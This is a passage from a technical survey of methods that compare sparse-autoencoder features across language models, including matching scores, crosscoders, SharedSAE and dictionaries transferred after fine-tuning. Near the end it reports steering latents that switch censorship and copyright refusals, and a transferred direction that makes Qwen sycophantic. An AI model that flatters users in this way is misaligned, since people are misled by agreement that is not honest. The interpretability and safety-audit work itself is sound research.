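|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version, layer 12 of both | About 50% | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 11, and Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | Typically 20% | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 of both | 7% | 0.30 | – |

Random pairing gave SVCCA scores of about 0.01 in both Gemma comparisons. Middle layers generally matched best, while the earliest layer of each model matched no better than chance. However, the low RSA scores suggest that one model's arrangement of latents is partly a linear transformation of the other's, but that the latents closest together in one model are often not the closest in the other.

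Groups of related latents sometimes matched more closely. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, 24 pairs related to emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 when Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs. Month names had an RSA score of 0.76, compared with 0.09 to 0.46 for the other groups, which fits the finding that several models represent the months on a circle. But for Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, the score for countries could plausibly have arisen by chance.

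Discarding poor matches can raise similarity scores substantially. Between layer 2 of Pythia-70M and layer 3 of Pythia-160M, removing matches in which several latents shared a partner raised the SVCCA score from 0.03 to 0.35. In a test with two dictionaries for the same tiny model, removing latents for full stops and padding raised the score from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing latents for randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73.

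Lan and colleagues suggest that a latent that fires on an exclamation mark may represent something about the preceding sentence, so two such latents can fire together without representing the same thing. That is a reasonable ground for dropping them. But requiring shared tokens also selects the pairs most likely to agree, so a score of 0.70 applies only to the best-matched fifth of the dictionary's latents.

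Lan and colleagues' controls are harder to interpret. Dictionaries for a normal Pythia-70M and one with random weights had very low similarity, as expected. But similarity between two dictionaries for the same normal model, differing only in their seed, averaged 0.376 at matching layers. Lan and colleagues attribute this to short training, since they trained these dictionaries on 100 million tokens, about 1% as many as the published Pythia dictionaries. The Gemma models have no seed baseline, so it is unknown how close 0.70 is to the highest score such dictionaries could reach.

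### Letting one latent have several partners

Both studies, from 2024, match each latent with a single partner. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) allows a latent's match to be split among several partners. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the most efficient way to move a quantity from one set of places to another.

Each latent gets a weight, its average squared strength as a share of the dictionary's total. Moving weight from latent j in one dictionary to latent k in the other has the cost

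c = 2(1 − s), where s = average of zⱼzₖ / √(average of zⱼ² × average of zₖ²)

The cost is 0 if the two latents always fire in proportion and 2 if they never fire together. The plan must move all the weight out of one dictionary and exactly fill the other. The method finds the plan with the lowest total cost, after adding a small term that spreads the weight slightly and makes the calculation easier. The total cost measures how much the dictionaries differ.

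Without the spreading term, 64% of the "legal term" latent's weight goes to the contracts latent and 36% to the courts latent. Its similarities to them are 0.8 and 0.6, so the costs are 0.4 and 0.8, and the total is 0.64 × 0.4 + 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.54. The plan identifies both partners, which a one-to-one match can't do, but the split still adds to the measured difference between the dictionaries.

Absorption produces a different pattern of weights. In the earlier example, a fifth of the parent's inputs also contained the child. When the correct dictionary is compared with the absorbed one, 80% of the parent latent's weight goes to the other parent latent and 20% to the latent that has absorbed it. These shares are exact only when the latents involved are considered alone, because in a full dictionary other latents can also receive some of the weight.

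So far, Suvorikova and colleagues have tested the method only on dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds. In one pair from a tiny model trained on children's stories, both latents fired most on "mom", "dad" and "my". The first latent sent 98.75% of its weight to the second, but this filled only 54.76% of the second's weight. A yes-or-no match would not have shown that the second latent covers much more than the first.

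In tests on three larger models, the weakest latents held about 10% of the weight but caused 28% to 40% of the total difference. In the tiny model, the same dictionaries agreed slightly less on texts about families than on texts about animals, but a test with ten seeds in the larger models found no clear difference between the two topics.

The method could be applied to two models that share a tokenizer, since the cost depends only on when latents fire. It wouldn't establish the same use, however. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have the same direction and never fire together, or always fire together and have directions at right angles, even when both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly. They also derive a formula for the effect of removing a latent, which holds when the rest of the network responds linearly:

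similarity of effects = similarity of firing × cosine of the changes in output

With a firing similarity of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.5, the similarity of effects is 0.45. Two models with the same vocabulary score the same next tokens, so a researcher could compare features' effects on those scores even when the models' directions aren't comparable. This would test shared use more directly than any of the matching studies do.

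### Sparse features and raw activations

If superposition hides shared features, then models should look more alike when compared by their dictionary features than by their raw activations. Bangachev and colleagues tested this on 30 representations of captioned photographs, from text, image and combined models of up to 4 billion parameters. For each photograph or caption, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each of two models and scored the fraction that the models had in common.

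Repeating the count with the latents of TopK dictionaries usually gave a higher overlap than with raw activations, especially between text models and image models. The few exceptions were mostly pairs of models that worked with the same kind of data. One family of image models had unusually low overlap with the others in its raw activations, but this gap largely disappeared with the latents.

Some of the gain may come simply from the offsets in a sparse autoencoder, which can have an effect similar to subtracting a model's average activation. Bangachev and colleagues found that this subtraction consistently made models more alike. Two models can also agree about which inputs are neighbours without having matching latents. Both could place a beach photograph near other beach photographs, even if one has a single latent for beaches and the other has separate latents for sand and sea.

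Other studies mostly agree. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) reports that one system's latents usually predict another system's activations better than its raw activations do. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) compared image classifiers trained with different seeds. In one of them, ResNet50, latents matched better than neurons at a deep layer but worse at an intermediate one, so a dictionary can add differences between models as well as remove them.

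### How much of the mismatch comes from the dictionaries

The average scores suggest, as a rough estimate, that most of the mismatch between Pythia and Mamba in the features these dictionaries capture comes from the dictionaries. A perfect match would score 1, and the Pythia-Mamba average is 0.26 below that. Two sets of dictionaries for the same Pythia model already average 0.19 below, about three quarters of the gap. Retraining the language model adds 0.05, and changing the architecture adds 0.02.

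The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Two models might have the same features at slightly different strengths, which could be enough for one dictionary to split or absorb a feature that the other keeps whole. The calculation would count that as a difference between the models. If both dictionaries hedge in the same way, their latents match well even though both are wrong. The calculation also leaves out features that neither dictionary captures, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rare features may be the ones that differ between models.

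There is independent evidence that models represent rare concepts less consistently. Bangachev and colleagues compared how language models and text-embedding models represent common English words, without using sparse autoencoders. Agreement fell steadily as the words became less frequent, even among words that every model reads as a single token. Rare latents are also the least likely to recur when autoencoders are trained with different seeds, so both the models and the autoencoders probably contribute to poor matching for rare concepts. No study has yet separated the two effects.

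If a latent from one model has no match in the other, that is poor evidence that the other model lacks the concept. A better test is to train a linear probe for the concept on each model's activations. If both probes work, the dictionaries are the likely cause of the mismatch. If only one works, the models probably differ, although the other model could still represent the concept in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

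## Training one dictionary for several models and adding new ones

Much of the mismatch between two models' latents comes from training their dictionaries separately. Training one shared dictionary for both models avoids this, and people only have to describe its latents once. Sharing a dictionary is easiest when one model is a modified copy of the other.

### Reusing a dictionary after fine-tuning

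Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, for example to turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model that answers questions. The chat model starts from the base model's weights, so its activations may still use the same directions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this at a middle layer of Mistral-7B in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They trained one dictionary on the base model and another on the chat model, then ran the chat model with its activations replaced by each dictionary's reconstructions in turn.

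| Result on the chat model | Chat dictionary | Base dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 101 | 126 |
| Explained variance | 0.692 | 0.609 |
| Prediction loss (1.70 with the activation intact) | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| Loss recovered | 0.990 | 0.989 |

The base dictionary is usable on the chat model, but a dictionary trained on that model is better. The base dictionary uses a quarter more latents, explains less variance, and adds 0.10 to the loss instead of 0.08. Loss recovered is almost the same for both, but it is measured against a baseline loss of 10.37, so any decent reconstruction scores well.

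These figures exclude the less than 1% of activations with unusually large norms, which occur mostly at the start-of-text token and at line breaks. The base dictionary reconstructed these so badly that the errors spread through the model. Training it on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations fixed this and made it about as accurate as the chat dictionary, which was trained on 800 million tokens. Kissane and colleagues didn't check whether the retrained dictionary's latents were as interpretable as the chat dictionary's.

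Transfer failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose chat weights are unusually far from its base weights. A later post, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) Transfer Across Base and Finetuned Language Models?*, also found good transfer on Mistral-7B and poor transfer on a fine-tuned Gemma 2B. Its comparison of individual latents suggested that some still worked on the fine-tuned Gemma model, even though the dictionary as a whole did badly.

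Transfer also depends on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Dictionaries trained on the base model worked on the instruction-tuned version at five layers from 1 to 23. At layer 27, the deepest one tested, they did clearly worse than dictionaries trained on the instruction-tuned version.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied published Gemma dictionaries to models after deleting some of their weights. In Gemma 3 1B, the unexplained share of the variance was 0.011 before deletion. Deleting half the weights raised it to 0.024 with a method that used typical activations to choose the weights, and to 0.077 with a method that deleted the smallest weights. The second method also lowered L0 from 11.4 to 4.5.

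Even when a dictionary transfers well on average, a single latent can be misleading. Suppose fine-tuning rotates a feature's direction from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6). The old latent's activation is then 0.8 even though the feature's strength is still 1, so fine-tuning seems to have weakened the feature.

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied dictionaries in this way to three models that had been further trained with six methods of learning from human preferences. One method, ORPO, sharply reduced the activation of the latent they tracked in the Llama and Qwen models. The feature may have weakened, or its direction may have changed. ORPO also damaged the Llama model in general, lowering its score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12. The dictionaries were trained on only 200,000 tokens, so this is weak evidence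 about any one feature.

A dictionary trained on the base model also has no latents for concepts the model learned during fine-tuning, which are often what safety researchers want to find.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder trains on both models at once. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2024. It reads the two models' activations for the same token and produces a single list of strengths z, but each latent has two decoder directions, one for each model:

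x̂_base = D_base z + c_base

x̂_chat = D_chat z + c_chat

The loss adds up the errors of the two copies. Unlike those of an ordinary autoencoder, the directions may have any length, and the lengths indicate how much each model uses the latent. The L1 penalty therefore includes them:

λ × sum of zⱼ (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖) over all latents j

Comparing the two lengths then gives a score for each latent:

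score = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / the larger of the two)

A latent scores 0.5 if its base and chat directions are equally long, and 1 if its base direction has length zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent shared if it scores 0.4 to 0.6, base-only if it scores below 0.1, and chat-only if it scores above 0.9. A chat-only latent therefore has a base direction less than a fifth as long as its chat direction. The L1 penalty can produce such latents for concepts that both models have, so a chat-only latent does not by itself show that fine-tuning created the concept.

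### How the L1 penalty creates false differences

One cause is what Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has a strength of 0.4 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and λ is 0.2. As in an ordinary autoencoder, the penalty takes λ/2 = 0.1 off the latent's contribution to each copy, leaving 0.3 for the chat model and nothing for the base model. The base direction therefore shrinks to zero, and the latent scores 1. Without the penalty, the base direction would be a quarter as long as the chat direction, and the latent would score 0.875, which is outside the chat-only range.

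The other cause is that the penalty doesn't favour one shared latent over two separate ones. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in both models. A shared latent with a direction of length 1 for each model has a penalty of λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire on the same inputs have a penalty of λ each, so their total is also 2λ. The crosscoder may then show one concept disappearing and another appearing when nothing has changed. Minder and colleagues call this split latent decoupling, and they found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with identical directions.

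BatchTopK should reduce both problems. It doesn't penalise the lengths, so it doesn't reward shrinking a useful base direction to zero. It also favours the shared latent because it takes up one slot instead of the two that separate latents need.

To check individual latents, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a chat-only latent is present in the base model after all. They take the latent's strengths z and its chat direction d, and find the multiplier β that brings βzd as close as possible to a target y:

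minimise the sum of ‖β z d − y‖² over all inputs

One target is the part of the base activation that the copy misses. In the shrinkage example, that part contains the feature at 0.1 and the latent contributes 0.3 to the chat copy, so β is 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33. Repeating this for the chat model, without subtracting the latent's own contribution from the target, gives 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33. The ratio of the first β to the second is 0.25, the feature's true strength in the base model relative to the chat model.

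They calculate the same ratio with the two copies as targets. In the decoupling example it is 1, because the base-only latent supplies the feature to the base copy. A latent counts as truly chat-specific only if its ratio is below 0.2 for the missed parts and below 0.5 for the copies.

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder, both at an L0 of 100, on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed the test. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents passed, including latents for false information, personal questions and several grounds for refusing a request. The L1 crosscoder's problem also appeared in Llama 3 models and in an L1 crosscoder that another group had trained.

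This test checks for the chat direction in the base model, so it would count a concept as new even if fine-tuning had only rotated it. Sinha and colleagues also measure the angle between a latent's directions in the two models, which can reveal a rotation, but only if the crosscoder represents both versions of the concept with the same latent.

### Reserving latents for each model

The β test doesn't work for separately trained models, because their directions aren't comparable. Crosscoders can still work for these models, because each model has its own encoder and decoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply them across model families.

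An ordinary crosscoder tends towards shared latents, because a latent that helps to reconstruct both models usually lowers the loss more. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had, on average, 11% of their combined length in the Qwen direction. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder therefore divides the latents into three groups before training:

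- latents that can reconstruct only model A
- latents that can reconstruct only model B
- latents that can reconstruct both

A latent reserved for A has no direction in B at all, and B's error has no influence on it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the new design on synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two models. It recovered more of those 102 than an ordinary crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is probably the case for real models. It also produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts in reserved latents or latents that matched no concept. They consider this a worthwhile trade-off for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than investigating a false one.

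For real models, they score how exclusive a latent is as follows:

1. Fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's.
2. Use the map to carry the latent's direction across.
3. Steer each model with its own version of the direction, and have a language model rate how similar the effects are, from 1 to 5.
4. Subtract the rating from 6.

The reserved latents got the maximum score of 5 more often than the most one-sided latents of an ordinary crosscoder. But a poor map also produces a high score, so a high score doesn't prove that the other model lacks the concept.

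The reserved latents revealed differences that people might want to know about. Qwen3-8B had a latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and steering with it increased or decreased censorship on sensitive topics. Llama had one for American exceptionalism. In a comparison of GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, GPT-OSS had a latent that controlled whether it refused to reproduce copyrighted text.

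Jiralerspong and Bricken also used the shared latents to transfer a steering direction from Llama to Qwen. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic and found the shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it. They then averaged the same latents' Qwen directions, weighted by that similarity. Steering Qwen with the result made it sycophantic in much the same way. No single latent had a similarity above 0.38 to the original direction, so the transfer didn't depend on the dictionary already having a sycophancy latent.

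The user sets the number of exclusive latents, so that number is not a finding. Reserving 5% of this crosscoder's 131,072 latents sets aside more than 6,500, and training will use them for something no matter how similar the models are.

### One set of latents for four language models

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, have the opposite aim, which is to find latents that serve every model and that still work when only one model is running. They used Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which come from different laboratories and split text into tokens differently. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, of which 128 may fire at a time. Training has four parts:

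1. **Align the text.** The procedure, which extends one by Jiralerspong and Bricken, starts with one token from each model and keeps adding a token to whichever piece of text is shortest, until all four pieces match. It then uses each model's activation at the last token of its piece. One token each was enough in 93% of cases.
2. **Encode each activation.** Every model has its own encoder, which gives a strength for each of the 32,768 latents.
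3. **Vote on which latents fire.** Scale each model's list of strengths to length 1, add up the lists, and keep the 128 latents with the highest totals. All four models use these latents, each at its own original strengths.
4. **Reconstruct.** Every model has its own decoder, which copies the activation from the model's own strengths and also from each other model's.

The votes need scaling because the length of a typical activation differs between these models by a factor of up to about 1,000. In this made-up example with two models, only one latent may fire.

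| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths in model A | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Strengths in model B | 0 | 600 | 800 |
| Total without scaling | 3 | 604 | 800 |
| Total with scaling | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Without scaling, latent 3 wins, although it is inactive in model A. With scaling, latent 2 wins, and it is active in both models, with a strength of 4 in model A and 600 in model B. In an early version that added the unscaled strengths, Gemma accounted for 93% of the vote.

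The loss is the sum of the average error in reconstructing each model's activations from its own strengths, the average error in reconstructing them from other models' strengths, and a small term that revives dead latents. Each error is divided by the squared length of the activation. Before using A's strengths to reconstruct B, the method multiplies them by the length of B's list divided by the length of A's. In the example this ratio is 1,000 / 5 = 200, so A's strength of 4 becomes 800, compared with B's own 600.

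Someone who runs only one of the four models can't use a vote among all four to select latents, so half of the training steps use one model, picked at random, to select the latents for all four. In an early test, adding these steps raised the explained variance from 0.155 to 0.727 when only Gemma was used to select the latents.

The models share a numbering of latents but not their directions, since each model has its own encoder and decoder. Latent 8319, for example, fires on the word "free" in all four models, so a description of it in one model also applies to the others.

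### Results, and two earlier designs

Two earlier methods also give each model its own encoder and decoder around a common list of latents. In USAE, which Thasarathan and colleagues introduced in 2025 for image models, one randomly chosen model encodes each batch and all the models decode it. SPARC, by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues (2026), adds up each latent's strength across all the models and picks the latents with the highest totals, without balancing the models' contributions. It also scales every activation to length 1 at the start, which discards information about how strong the activation was.

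Ognev and colleagues trained both methods on their four language models. In this table, latents are selected separately for each model, and the reconstruction and prediction figures are averages over the four.

| | Explained variance | Loss recovered | Output divergence | Correlation between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dictionaries | 0.831 | 0.963 | 0.274 | 0.428 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.957 | 0.330 | 0.785 |
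| USAE | 0.760 | 0.925 | 0.515 | 0 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.770 | 1.534 | 0 |

Loss recovered here uses the average activation as its baseline, which is stricter than using zero. Output divergence compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the copy, and 0 means they are identical. The correlation is the median over latents. For the separate dictionaries, each latent is first paired with its best match in the other model.

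Sharing therefore lowers the explained variance by about 3%. The divergence is 20% higher on average and 66% higher for Qwen3, so sharing affects the models' predictions more than loss recovered indicates. The main benefit is a higher correlation, 1.8 times that from matching separate dictionaries after training. This is also slightly higher than the 0.77 that Ognev and colleagues found when they matched two dictionaries trained on the same Qwen3 model with different seeds. The shared dictionary has as many weights as four separate ones, because it has four encoders and four decoders.

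The median correlations of zero make USAE and SPARC look worse than they are. On a typical token, the four SPARC encoders agree on 49 of the 128 latents, compared with 59 for SharedSAE. Gemma uses only about 7,700 of the SPARC latents, and its correlations with the other models on these latents are about 0.75. The median is zero because the other three models also use many rare latents on which they don't agree. Ognev and colleagues also trained the competing methods themselves, and took the correlations from shorter runs than those used for the other columns.

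### Whether joint training forces the agreement

SharedSAE's training rewards using the same latents across models, so the agreement between models could be a product of the training. SPARC shows that this can happen. Its median correlation is 0.937, higher than SharedSAE's 0.901, when latents are selected jointly across all four models, but falls to zero when they are selected separately for each model.

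Ognev and colleagues reply that SharedSAE's correlation is still 0.785 when each model's latents are selected separately. All four models agree on 59 latents, compared with about 3 expected by chance. On Wikipedia text, which was not in the dictionary's training data, the correlation was 0.72. In an early test, removing the loss term for reconstructing one model's activations from another's latent strengths reduced the correlation from 0.874 to 0.698, so that term accounts for only part of the agreement.

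This shows that the agreement does not come only from the joint vote. However, the encoders have still learned to produce matching activations, and they can do so even when the models organise a concept differently. Suppose model A has one feature for legal terms, while model B has separate features for contracts and courts. B's encoder can add the two directions and fire on both kinds of term. The shared latent then fires on the same terms in both models, which hides the difference between them.

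Each encoder receives only its own model's activation, so the agreement is good evidence that the models contain the same information, but weaker evidence that they divide it into the same features.

The design also affects how many differences between models a researcher finds. In SharedSAE, a search among the least correlated latents that only one model seemed to use found 24 (0.07% of the dictionary) that actually responded in one model and not in the others. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserves thousands of latents for individual models. The two studies used different models, but a gap this large probably comes mostly from what each method rewards.

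### Attaching a new model

To add a model later, Ognev and colleagues freeze everything they have trained and give the new model its own encoder and decoder. The original models jointly determine which latents fire for each piece of text, and the new encoder and decoder learn to use those latents. As before, the new model alone determines which latents fire half of the time. One run takes about an hour or less on a single GPU.

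They tested this by leaving out each of the four models in turn, training on the other three, and attaching the fourth. On average, the attached model reached 98% of the explained variance of its own separate dictionary. Three new models did about as well:

- **Qwen3.5-2B**, in which three of every four blocks use a different form of attention from the original models, reached 97%. Without the steps in which it chose alone, it reached only about 43%.
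- **Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct**, a fine-tuned version of one of the originals, reached 101%.
- **Hunyuan-1.8B**, from a laboratory with no model among the original four, also reached 101%.

A simpler approach is to fit a linear map from the new model to one of the originals and use the original's encoder and decoder. For Gemma this reached only 69%. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* uses such maps to move a small model's dictionary to a larger model and save training compute.

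Attaching a model is worthwhile mainly if the latents' descriptions remain correct. Ognev and colleagues had a language model describe a sample of 100 latents and scored each description on each of the four original models. Most latents had no clear description. Only about 11% of latent-model pairs reached the required clarity of 0.9, similar to the 4% to 10% for separate dictionaries. Clear descriptions carried over fairly well, since those that reached 0.9 on at least one model averaged 0.85 across all four.

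In another test, a language model described each of 90 latents four times, once from each model's examples, and the four descriptions named the same concept for 88 of them. Those latents came from a group chosen partly for high correlation between models, so the result is weak evidence about the rest. The evidence for attached models covers only six latents, for concepts such as praise and uncertainty. Their strengths in the attached models had correlations of 0.64 to 0.99 with their strengths in the original models.

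### Shared directions for image models

The Gated Bottleneck SAE shares the directions as well as the numbering. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, first convert every model's activations to the same number of dimensions with a fixed random map. A single encoder then serves all the models. Each latent has a gate g between 0 and 1, which training adjusts:

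copy = D_shared (g ⊙ z) + D_private ((1 − g) ⊙ z)

D_shared is the same for all models, and each model has its own D_private. A latent with a strength of 2 and a gate of 0.9 contributes 1.8 through its shared direction and 0.2 through its private one. A penalty on g(1 − g) pushes each gate g towards 0 or 1, so each latent becomes mostly shared or mostly private. Training therefore determines how many latents are shared, but the number depends on the loss weights, and Zhu and Luo have no principled way to set the weight of the gate penalty.

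On three image models, the full dictionary explained 60% of the variance, compared with 61% for USAE, 55% for SPARC and 71% for separate dictionaries. The shared directions alone explained 54% when each model's activations were reconstructed from its own feature strengths. Zhu and Luo compare this with 20% for USAE and 41% for SPARC, but those figures are for reconstructing one model's activations from another model's feature strengths. That is harder, so the comparison doesn't show that the new method shares more.

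Zhu and Luo also added CLIP, an image model not used in the original training, by training a new input map and a private dictionary for it. The reconstruction explained 83% of the variance, but the shared directions alone explained only about half. They have not tested the method on language models.

### Whether a shared latent has the same effect in each model

A latent can fire on the same text in two models without having the same effect in both, so Ognev and colleagues also added each latent's direction to the activations and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. For a typical latent, two models shared 19% of these tokens, compared with none for mismatched latents. The true agreement is probably higher, since this measure doesn't count translations as matches. For example, a latent for geological layers promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3.

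They also steered the four models with 12 latents. At a moderate strength, the share of texts that expressed the latent's concept rose by 0.16 to 0.22 in every model, while random latents changed it by at most 0.04. Latents for broad topics worked best, and those that detect single words, such as month names, never worked. A latent that steers one model is therefore a good candidate for steering another, but its effect needs to be tested in each model.

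All four original models have between one and two billion parameters, and the training text was English. The main results come from one layer in each model, about 85% of the way through. Nobody yet knows whether the method works as well on much larger models, or how much a model with unusual abilities would lose by using latents selected using smaller models.

The tests also don't measure absorption or hedging, and a shared dictionary could spread these errors. If the dictionary's latent for words beginning with S doesn't fire on "short", the encoder for every model added later will learn the same gap, because it trains on the latents that the original models selected.
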